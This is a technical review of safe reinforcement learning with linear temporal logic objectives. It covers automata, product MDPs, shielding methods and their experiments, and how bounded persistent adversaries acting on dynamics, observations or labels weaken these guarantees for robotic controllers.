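# Safe reinforcement learning with linear temporal logic objectives: existing approaches and where they fail under persistent adversarial inputs

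## Temporal logic, reinforcement learning and the persistent adversary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward from its environment. Safe reinforcement learning adds conditions that the agent has to respect, such as never driving into a wall. Designers can write such conditions precisely in linear temporal logic (LTL), a small formal language for statements about infinite sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An agent with an LTL objective has to learn behaviour that makes a given formula true.

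The usual mathematical model treats every disturbance to the agent as random, but some disturbances are deliberate and can come at the worst moment, repeatedly. In 2020, Sun and Vamvoudakis used the term "persistent adversarial inputs" in *Continuous-Time Safe Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints in Adversarial Environments* for bounded inputs to a control system that they assumed to be worst-case rather than random. The opponent behind such inputs is a persistent adversary. It can act at every step and chooses each action to make the formula fail, limited only by stated bounds.

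### A robot with two routes

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. These probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose actions.

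Suppose a robot carries parcels from A to B and must never fall. It can cross an exposed ledge in 3 steps or take a railed detour in 10. In normal weather, a gust comes with probability 0.01 at each step. A gust on the ledge tips the robot off, and it stays where it lands, while a gust on the detour only cancels the step, and the robot tries again. One crossing of the ledge succeeds with probability $0.99^3$, about 0.970, and a hundred in a row with probability $0.99^{300}$, about 0.049. The detour always gets the robot to B eventually, after 10.1 steps on average.

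A reinforcement learner does not start out with these numbers. It sees only which state follows which action, and what reward $r_t$ comes with step $t$. Its usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted return

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the same sum for a run that starts there. Q-learning, a classic algorithm for this problem, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates converge to the right values if the learner tries every action in every state again and again. For the robot that includes the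 ledge, so it will fall many times before it has a good policy. Safety during learning is therefore a separate demand from safety of what the agent has learned.

Rewards alone can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing otherwise, and that $\gamma=0.99$, so that a delivery after $k$ steps is worth $0.99^k$. The ledge then has an expected value of about 0.94 and the detour about 0.90, so an optimal learner will take the ledge and fall on roughly three trips in a hundred. A penalty for falling makes the detour the better choice if it is more than about 1.3 times the delivery reward, but this threshold depends on the discount, the wind and the lengths of the routes. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the difficulty of expressing goals as rewards as the reason researchers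 have become interested in LTL as an alternative.

### Formulas about infinite runs

Temporal logic came into computer science as a tool for proving programs correct. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) had in mind programs such as operating systems, which should never halt and so have no final output to check. He argued that correctness reduces to two main ideas: invariance, a property that holds throughout the run, and eventuality, a guarantee that one situation will eventually follow another.

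An LTL formula describes a sequence of labels. The label of a state is the set of basic propositions, such as $\mathit{atB}$ or $\mathit{fallen}$, that hold in it, and a run of the MDP yields an infinite sequence of labels $b_0b_1b_2\ldots$. The constant "true" and every basic proposition $p$ are formulas. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are formulas, so are $\neg\varphi_1$ ("not"), $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$ ("and"), and the temporal formulas $\mathbf{X}\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_1\mathbf{U}\varphi_2$.

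A proposition $p$ holds at position $i$ if $b_i$ contains it. The formula $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds at $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$. The formula $\varphi_1\mathbf{U}\varphi_2$ ("until") holds at $i$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some position $j\ge i$ and $\varphi_1$ holds at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$. The other two operators are abbreviations. "Eventually" is $\mathbf{F}\varphi=\text{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$, and "always" is $\mathbf{G}\varphi=\neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$.

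Yang and colleagues translate three textbook control tasks into temporal logic. Balancing a pole on a cart is $\mathbf{G}\,\mathit{up}$, which requires the pole to be up at every step. Driving an underpowered car out of a valley is $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$. Swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}\,\mathit{up}$, which allows the pendulum to fall repeatedly at first as long as it stays up from some moment on. Reversing the operators gives the weaker formula $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{up}$, which allows the pendulum to fall any number of times as long as it always comes up again.

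For the robot, a single delivery reads

$$\varphi_{\text{once}}=\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atB},$$

and a delivery service that never stops reads

$$\varphi_{\text{again}}=\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atA}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atB}.$$

Both formulas combine two kinds of requirement, safety and liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions now in use. A formula is a safety formula if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) uses the common name "bad prefix" for such a beginning. $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ is a safety formula, and any history that contains a fall is a bad prefix. A formula is a liveness formula if every finite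 history has some continuation that satisfies it. $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atB}$ is a liveness formula, because the delivery may still come after a million steps without one. The continuation only has to be logically possible, even if the environment rules it out. The MDP prevents a robot lying below the ledge from ever reaching B, but nothing in the labels so far contradicts $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atB}$.

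In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use a warehouse robot much like this one, which should not drop a parcel and should eventually deliver it. They point out that liveness becomes apparent only in the infinite limit. A monitor can raise an alarm when the robot first drops a parcel, but it can never raise one for a missed delivery.

Many formulas are neither pure safety nor pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their construction takes the smallest safety property that contains the original, then intersects it with a liveness property that excludes the extra runs. For $\varphi_{\text{once}}$ the safety part is $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$, which also allows runs where the robot stays upright forever but never reaches B. The liveness part, "eventually at B or eventually fallen",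 excludes those runs. The "until" formula $\neg\mathit{fallen}\,\mathbf{U}\,\mathit{atB}$ also splits into a safety part, that the robot doesn't fall before it reaches B, and a liveness part, that it eventually reaches B.

The distinction between safety and liveness formulas matters when an adversary is trying to cause a violation. The adversary needs to succeed only once to violate a safety formula permanently, but to violate a liveness formula it must obstruct the system forever or drive it into a state from which it cannot satisfy the formula.

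### From a formula to an automaton to a product

The best policy for an LTL formula may need memory. In the endless delivery job, a robot halfway along the detour should walk towards whichever of A and B it visited less recently, but it cannot determine which that is from its position alone. An automaton provides this memory through a finite set of states that track progress towards satisfying or violating the formula. It reads one label per step and moves between these states.

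For $\varphi_{\text{once}}$, three automaton states are enough: "under way", "delivered" and "violated". The label $\mathit{atB}$ moves the automaton from "under way" to "delivered", and $\mathit{fallen}$ moves it from either of these to "violated", which it never leaves. For the safety part alone, an ordinary finite automaton that recognises the bad prefixes is enough, as in the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Endless tasks need a rule about infinite runs. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it visits some accepting state infinitely often. For $\varphi_{\text{again}}$, the automaton can alternate between "due at A" and "due at B", pass for one step through an accepting state "round complete" after each delivery, and move to "violated" on a fall. Visiting "round complete" infinitely often is then equivalent to delivering for ever without falling. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in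 *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed how to tell from a Büchi automaton's structure whether it describes a safety or a liveness property, and how to split it when it describes neither.

The product joins the automaton to the MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves as before and the automaton follows by reading the new label. With $L(s')$ for the label of $s'$ and $\delta$ for the automaton's transition rule,

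$$P^{\otimes}\Big((s,q),\,a,\,\big(s',\delta(q,L(s'))\big)\Big)=P(s,a,s'),$$

and a move to $s'$ paired with any other automaton state has probability 0.

The robot's world has 14 positions: A, B, two stops on the ledge, nine on the detour, and the ground below. Combining these with the four automaton states for $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ gives a product with 56 states, some of them unreachable. "Halfway along the detour, due at B" and "halfway along the detour, due at A" are different product states, so a policy that depends only on the current product state is good enough.

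However, the automaton can be far larger than the formula. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, warn that the blow-up can be doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin automata, a common type. They use a more compact limit-deterministic automaton, and their algorithm computes product states only when the agent needs them.

### What makes an adversary persistent

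In normal weather, a gust is equally likely on the ledge, on the detour and in the yard at A, whatever the robot is about to do. An adversary that chooses the gusts waits until the robot steps onto the ledge, so the first crossing fails with certainty. The figure of 0.970 depended on both the ledge and the normal weather, so it does not apply when an adversary controls the gusts.

A single shock lies between these cases. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) studies games in which a controller's move sometimes goes wrong, and computes how many such disturbances each position can tolerate. In its example, Alice has to fetch water in a clay jug. If she sends her little brother Charlie, he may drop the jug, and one mishap is a disaster. If she sends Bob, her father may be angry with her for shirking, which she can tolerate any finite number of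 times but not forever. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. For the robot, taking the ledge is like sending Charlie, because one gust is enough to cause failure. Taking the detour is like sending Bob, because the robot can withstand any finite number of gusts, with $k$ gusts adding $k$ steps. Under an endless series of gusts, the robot on the detour avoids falling but stands still forever and never makes its delivery.

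Neider and colleagues treat disturbances as rare events without hostile intent, because an environment that decided when disturbances occur could violate the specification at will. This is a fair objection to an adversary without limits, and it is why the definition includes stated bounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, also restrict their adversary, because arbitrary changes can make the problem trivial. It can replace the true state only with one from a set of allowed neighbours, such as the readings within a sensor's margin of error. That bound applies separately at each step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead sets a budget $\epsilon$ for the whole run, requiring that $\big(\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_p^p\big)^{1/p}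 \le \epsilon$, where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$.

The choice between these bounds matters for LTL. An adversary with a fixed budget for an infinite run has less left after each attack, so a requirement that something happen infinitely often may still be met once the budget is used up. With a per-step bound, the adversary can keep attacking throughout the run.

How tight the bound should be is a matter of judgement, and allowing attacks that are too severe has drawbacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a narrow bridge that resembles the ledge. If the attacker may corrupt everything while the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. If another path is only slightly worse, a robust policy should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only way, the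 attack has to stay weak enough to leave some means of recovery, or the agent has nothing to learn. In the paper's grid-world illustration, a planner that guarded against a large set of attacks abandoned the goal.

### Where the adversary gets in

The gusts act on the system's motion, and such interference is usually modelled with a robust MDP, which replaces each fixed list of transition probabilities with a set of allowed ones. In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the environment sees the agent's action and the full history at every step, then picks any distribution from the set for that state and action. A robust version of the ledge might allow the chance of a gust to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05. The adversary will choose 0.05 on every step of the ledge, so a crossing succeeds with probability $0.95^3$, about 0.857. An attacker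 can also affect the motion by interfering with the agent's commands. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two earlier models of this. In one, the attacker's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability, and in the other the system carries out a blend of the two actions.

An adversary may instead corrupt the agent's observations without changing the environment. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists this among the most studied attacks on agents that use neural networks. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the agent observes $\nu(s)$ instead of the true state $s$ and acts on that observation, but the environment's next state depends on $s$. Their example is a car that plans its route from a faulty satellite position and hits a wall. Similarly, the robot could walk off the ledge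 without any wind because its position reading was half a metre out. A robust MDP does not describe this attack because it assumes that the agent always knows its true state. A policy built to withstand the strongest gusts may rely on that knowledge.

LTL objectives expose an agent to a further kind of attack that a plain reward function does not. At each step, a detector decides which propositions are true, and the automaton changes state based on those labels. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as they change state, and considers an attacker who can withhold labels from them. If such an attacker hides $\mathit{atB}$, the automaton stays in "under way" even though the robot is at B with its parcel. A forged $\mathit{atB}$ does more harm because the automaton moves to "delivered", and a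 robot that relies on it has no reason to go any further. The reported labels then satisfy the formula even though the real ones do not. An attacker who controls the labels does not need to influence the wind or access the position sensor.

### Two goals

Given a formula $\varphi$ and a policy $\pi$, the satisfaction probability $\Pr^{\pi}[\varphi]$ is the chance that a run satisfies $\varphi$ when the environment is random. Most LTL learners try to maximise it. If an adversary $\tau$ from some allowed set also acts, the probability depends on both, and the natural measure of a policy is its worst-case satisfaction probability, the lowest value to which any allowed adversary can push it. The best achievable figure is what Asadi and colleagues call the value:

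$$\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{\tau}\,\Pr{}^{\pi,\tau}[\varphi].$$

The order of the two operations matters because the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks its reply knowing that policy. If the robot always takes one route, the figures are as follows.

| Who controls the gusts | Ledge, $\varphi_{\text{once}}$ | Detour, $\varphi_{\text{once}}$ | Ledge, $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ | Detour, $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ |
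|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, 0.01 per step | 0.970 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary sets the chance, at most 0.05 per step | 0.857 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary with a single gust | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary with a gust for every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that uses the ledge scores 0 on the endless job even in normal weather, because a 3 per cent risk of failure on each crossing makes eventual failure certain. Tight limits on the adversary would not help this policy.

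Both routes score 0 in the bottom row, but the robot is wrecked on the ledge and only stuck on the detour. On the detour, the safety part $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ still holds with probability 1, and only the delivery fails. A robot that never leaves A also scores 0. Against an opponent this strong, the worst-case probability of the whole formula is the same for a wreck as for a delay, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. The safety and liveness parts are therefore worth evaluating separately.

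In the first three rows, the detour is better whichever goal the designer adopts, but a small change makes the goals conflict. Suppose the detour includes a lift that permanently breaks down with the robot inside on one trip in twenty, independently of the adversary. In normal weather, a single delivery now succeeds with probability 0.95 by the detour and 0.970 by the ledge, so a learner that maximises satisfaction probability takes the ledge. If an adversary can cause one gust, the probability of success falls to 0 by the ledge but stays at 0.95 by the detour.

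## Shields that forbid every unsafe action

The robot can learn from a penalty for falling only after it has fallen at least once, whereas a shield is meant to prevent even the first fall. A shield blocks or replaces the learner's actions when they could violate the specification, and the designer computes it before learning starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems. The paper defines safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety formula both during learning and afterwards.

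The shield enforces only the safety part of a specification. For the delivery robot, that part is $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$, and it has to learn to make deliveries from the reward.

### From a formula to a game

The designer starts with two automata. The first is the automaton that recognises the safety formula's bad prefixes. Here it reads actions as well as labels, and it has an error state for violations. The second is the abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that records what the agent may observe after each action. It must accept every sequence of actions and observations that the real environment can produce, and it may accept others. It contains no probabilities, and it can be finite even when the environment has infinitely many states.

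A shield needs more than the temporal logic formula, because it has to act before a violation becomes visible. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. Working out when it must brake requires a model of how the car moves.

The two automata together define a safety game between the agent and the environment. A game state $g=(q,q_M)$ pairs a state of the formula's automaton with a state of the abstraction. The players alternate. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides, let the agent choose an action $a$ first and the environment reply with a label $l$, after which both automata move to their next states. The agent wins if the play stays for ever in the set

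$$F^g=(F\times Q_M)\;\cup\;\big(Q\times(Q_M\setminus F_M)\big),$$

where $Q$ and $Q_M$ are the state sets of the two automata and $F$ and $F_M$ are their non-error states. The left-hand part contains the states in which the agent has not yet broken the formula. The right-hand part contains the states in which the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. These count as safe for the agent, even if it has broken the formula.

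The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. A simple loop computes it. Start with $W_0=F^g$, then repeatedly discard the states that have no safe action:

$$W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \delta(g,a,l)\in W_i \text{ for every label } l\}.$$

Here $\delta$ gives the next game state. The loop stops when a round removes no states, and $W$ is the set of states that remain. In each state of $W$, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in $W$ however the environment responds.

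Alechina and Logan illustrate this with three states, 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 is unsafe. The agent can stay or go. In state 1, the environment can move the agent to 2 whichever action it takes, so the loop removes state 1. In state 0, the agent can stay, so the loop keeps state 0. The shield therefore forbids going from 0 to 1, even though state 1 is not itself unsafe.

Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, but the game can be very large. Even for a safety formula, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the game and the shield grow with it.

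### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learner controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in any case. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to spare the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds:

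$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbf{G}(\mathit{level}>0)\wedge\mathbf{G}(\mathit{level}<100)\\ &\wedge\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close})\rightarrow\mathbf{XX}\,\mathit{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\mathit{close}\big)\\ &\wedge\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{close}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{open})\rightarrow\mathbf{XX}\,\mathit{open}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\mathit{open}\big).\end{aligned}$$

The formula's automaton needs six states to track whether the valve is open or closed and how long it has been so (one second, two seconds or longer). The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre. Their product has 600 states, and adding an error state and a state for impossible observations gives the game 602.

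Most of these states are winning, and the interesting ones lie near the two limits. If the learner opens the valve at 93 litres, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the level reaches 99. The automaton classifies anything above 99 as an overflow, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. At the lower limit, if the learner closes the valve when the level is between 3 and 4 litres, the level may drop below 3, then below 2, then below 1, which counts as dry, before the valve can open again. The shield can't rely on the outflow being zero, so it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

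### Before the learner or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, which amounts to deleting the unsafe actions from the MDP. A post-posed shield checks the action after the learner has chosen it, passes it on unchanged if it is safe, and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works for a policy that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

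When a shield replaces an action, the learner has to decide what reward to record for the action it proposed. Suppose it proposed stepping onto the ledge and the shield sent it along the detour. The learner can record a penalty for the ledge, and so learn that the ledge is a bad choice without ever having fallen. It can instead record the reward that the detour earned, but then the final policy may still propose the ledge, because the shield turns that proposal into the detour. Penalties do not reliably remove unsafe proposals from the final policy either, so the shield has to stay on after learning with either method.

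The learner can also rank several actions instead of submitting just one. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and picks one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. With three ranked actions, the learner can make up to four updates from a single step.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that learning still converges with a shield because the shield and the environment together form another MDP, the product of the two. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one, to the best policy that the shield permits. The argument requires the learner to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, since the valve's history, for example, affects what the valve may do next. For simple rules of the form "this must hold at every step", the learner can often do without the shield's state. The argument also requires a post-posed shield to draw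 substitute actions from a probability distribution that stays the same over time.

### What minimum interference means

The other property that Alshiekh and colleagues prove is minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only when it must. The proof takes a forbidden action and constructs an environment in which allowing it would be a mistake. In this environment, all outcomes that the abstraction permits are equally likely. The shield forbade the action because the environment had a winning reply to it in the game. A violation of a safety formula takes only finitely many steps, and every finite sequence that the abstraction permits has a positive probability, so the violation has a positive probability whatever the learner does afterwards.

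The constructed environment would tip the robot off the ledge with probability 0.5 at each step, compared with 0.01 for the real weather. The shield forbids the ledge in both cases because the abstraction records only that a gust is possible, and it would do the same if gusts came once in a billion steps. "Minimum" therefore means the least restriction that keeps the agent safe in every environment the abstraction covers. In the actual environment, the shield may forbid many actions that are almost harmless.

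In a drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues (2025), which Alechina and Logan reproduce, wind had a 5 per cent chance of blowing the drone off course, and the short route to its target ran between buildings. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take the longest route, around the outside, where it earned less reward than it did with shields that allowed a small risk.

### The experiments

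Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on learners of several kinds, from a plain Q-learning table to deep neural networks.

In a grid world of 9 by 9 cells, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a second grid, of 15 by 9 cells, an opponent circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. An unshielded learner that was penalised heavily for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. In the larger grid, only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. The other shielded learners settled on worse paths within about a hundred episodes, so a guarantee of convergence in the limit gives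 little assurance about any particular training run.

The car experiment used a far coarser abstraction. A neural network had to drive a car clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels and turning at most 7.5 degrees per step. The abstraction recorded only which side of the car, if any, had a wall less than 60 pixels away. With the shield, the network learned faster and the car never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

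In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the learner steered a submarine from the screen image alone. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shielded learner broke neither rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners all eventually found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

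The conference version (Alshiekh et al., 2018) replaced *Seaquest* with a game like Pac-Man on an 18-by-5 grid. The shield took less than 7 seconds to compute, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

These results show that a small shield can protect a complicated learner without slowing its learning. The experiments do not test what happens when the model is wrong, because the grid-world abstractions were exact and the *Seaquest* shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state instead of the screen.

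### A persistent adversary inside the abstraction

The safety game already has an opponent in it. At every step the environment may pick any reply that the abstraction permits, with full knowledge of what the agent has just done, and the winning region contains only states from which the agent survives all such replies. The proof of safety uses no probabilities. So for any policy $\pi$ that runs behind the shield from a state in the winning region,

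$$\inf_{\tau}\,\Pr{}^{\pi,\tau}[\varphi_{\text{safe}}]=1,$$

where $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety formula and $\tau$ ranges over all adversaries that stay within the abstraction. An adversary in control of the tank's pipes could hold the inflow at 2 litres and the outflow at zero for as long as it liked, and the tank would not overflow.

This guarantee is stronger than most learning methods can offer, and it needs no change to the shield. Könighofer and colleagues used it in another drone experiment, where they modelled a second drone as an adversary trying to collide with the first, so that the guarantee would hold however the second drone behaved. Alechina and Logan report that the shielded drone never broke the safety rule and learned its delivery task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed.

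The convergence result is less robust because it requires the shield and the environment to form an MDP, which has fixed transition probabilities. An adversary that adapts its tactics while the agent learns breaks this condition, even if it stays within the abstraction. In that case, the agent remains safe but is no longer guaranteed to learn to do its task well.

Suppose the designer of the ledge example includes gusts in the abstraction. A step on the ledge may then take the robot to the next stop or to the ground, and a step on the detour may take it to the next stop or leave it where it is. The loop starts with every position except the ground. The first round removes both stops on the ledge, because a gust can blow the robot to the ground whatever action it takes there. The next round removes nothing, because the robot can take the detour from A and from B. The winning region contains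 11 of the 14 positions, and the shield forbids stepping onto the ledge from either end. Endless gusts can still keep the robot from delivering, which is a liveness failure that this kind of shield does not address. If there were no detour, the only safe policy would be to stay put.

### A persistent adversary outside it

Suppose the designer leaves gusts out of the abstraction, perhaps because the robot was meant for indoor use. A step on the ledge then always leads to the next stop. Every position except the ground is winning, so the shield allows both routes. A learner rewarded only for deliveries will again choose the ledge.

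| | Gusts in the abstraction | Gusts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Routes the shield allows | Detour | Ledge and detour |
| Positions in the winning region | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Chance of not falling on one trip, normal weather | 1 | 0.970 by the ledge |
| Chance of not falling on one trip, adversary with a single gust | 1 | 0 by the ledge |

Alshiekh and colleagues state that the formula's error state can occur only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. If a gust that the abstraction ruled out makes the robot fall, the game counts the fall as a win for the robot, so the proof is still correct.

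Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice", but there is a good reason for it. The environment in the game may reply with any label, including impossible ones. If impossible replies counted as losses for the agent, the environment could usually win at once by giving one, and there would be no shield to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the agent only has to play correctly in environments that match the abstraction.

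This choice also leaves the agent exposed to later attacks by a persistent adversary. In the water-tank game, all impossible observations lead to a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Every action counts as safe there, so the shield stops restricting the learner for the rest of the run. Suppose that the robot's abstraction includes gusts, but assumes that on the detour they can only cancel a step. An adversary then blows the robot back two stops. The detour has rails, so this does no harm, but the abstraction did not allow for it. The shield therefore enters the paradise state and no longer forbids the ledge on the next trip. An engineer could close this gap, but not the larger one, by adding a rule that restarts the shield from the latest observation.

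An error in a numerical bound has the same effect as a missing event. If an adversary can raise the tank's inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The guarantee also assumes that the shield receives true labels, so it can fail if sensor readings are false.

Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, the shield needs information about which actions are safe in which states. This is a convincing argument for having a model, since the robot would otherwise have to learn what is unsafe by falling, but it doesn't justify trusting the model. A designer who expects an adversary also has to decide which events to include in the abstraction. Each added event closes off an attack but may also shrink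 the winning region. For example, if the abstraction allowed gusts strong enough to lift the robot over the rails, the shield would forbid the detour as well.

### Newer shields and the assumptions they remove

Later work keeps the basic construction and relaxes what the designer has to supply. For example, the original method needs finitely many states and actions, but real robots move through continuous space. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) write the specification in an extension of LTL that can express statements about real numbers, such as "the forward step is shorter than the distance to the obstacle". Before deployment, a solver checks that the specification is realizable, meaning that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies it. This check may never finish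 for the full extended logic, but Kim and colleagues prove that it always finishes for a restricted class of formulas, in which the current state and action determine the next values that matter for safety.

Kim and colleagues tested the shield on a robot that navigates among unknown obstacles with a laser scanner. Without the shield, two fully trained policies each collided in about 3 per cent of runs, and a third policy, which received no scanner readings, collided in 78 per cent. A shield against collisions reduced all three rates to zero. However, the robot oscillated on the spot under the third policy, so its success rate rose only from 22 to 40 per cent. They then added a rule against repeating recent actions and a step that chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. Success rose to 69 per cent, but collisions returned in about 1 per cent of runs because the scanner's separate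 beams did not detect everything.

The realizability check gives the most relevant result for an adversarial setting. One version of the shield always found a safe action in 500 test episodes, yet the solver showed that in some situations the shield would have none. Random testing had missed these situations, but a persistent adversary would look for them. The check is conservative because it covers every observation, even ones that can never occur. The guarantee still assumes that the designer knows the robot's safety-relevant motion and that this motion is deterministic, so it does not cover a push that the equations leave out.

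Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do not assume that the safety formula is fixed in advance. A robot exploring unknown terrain, for example, must avoid new obstacles as it discovers them. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles is infeasible, because 400 grid cells that may or may not contain an obstacle give $2^{400}$ combinations. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per cell beforehand. During the run, they combine the relevant shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow, and then removing states that are left with no action. The second step is necessary because two shields may each allow some action in a state but have no allowed action in common.

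When one shield replaces another, the robot may be somewhere the new shield has no safe action. The method therefore treats everything beyond the robot's field of view as forbidden, and keeps the old shield in use until the new one can take over. In 70 random navigation problems, the method was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step. Updates still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The vehicle in the model makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would not keep up in real time. In some simulations the vehicle also got stuck.

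This construction is also a game against an adversary, which may choose any disturbance within stated bounds at every step. In the experiments, the bounds were 0.01 for each coordinate of the position and 0.02 radians for the heading. A persistent adversary that respects the bounds cannot cause a collision. But the proof of a safe handover assumes that obstacles never move, so it does not cover an adversary that can push a crate into the robot's path.

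A designer may also be unsure of the dynamics themselves. Take a train that has to stop before a point $e$. It is at position $x$ with speed $v$, makes a decision every $T$ seconds, and can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$. The shield allows it to accelerate only if

$$x+vT+\tfrac{1}{2}AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e,$$

that is, if the train could accelerate for one whole interval and still brake to a halt in time. If $B$ is uncertain, a safe shield has to assume the weakest possible brakes. At 20 metres per second, with $T=1$ and $A=1$, the train needs 241 metres of clear track if $B=1$, but about 462 if the designer can vouch only for $B=0.5$.

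*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield narrow such bounds while the system runs. The designer proves once, with a proof assistant if necessary, that the shield is safe for any values within the bounds. As noisy measurements tighten the bounds, the shield permits more actions. Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong, but these chances add up to at most a fixed $\varepsilon$, so the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. To keep the bounds statistically valid, the agent may choose which measurements to combine only before seeing their values. The remaining risk comes from estimation errors, whereas some other shields knowingly permit actions with a small chance of harm.

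No shielded agent crashed in the experiments. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding an intruder, an unshielded learner crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in tests afterwards. The adaptive shield barely reduced performance, with an average return of 6.6 against 6.7 without a shield. A shield that could not learn from measurements averaged 4.5. The adaptive shield did better because it could learn which intruders follow the standard avoidance rules. It has to treat any other intruder as an adversary, but once measurements have shown that an intruder is following the rules, the aircraft can avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre.

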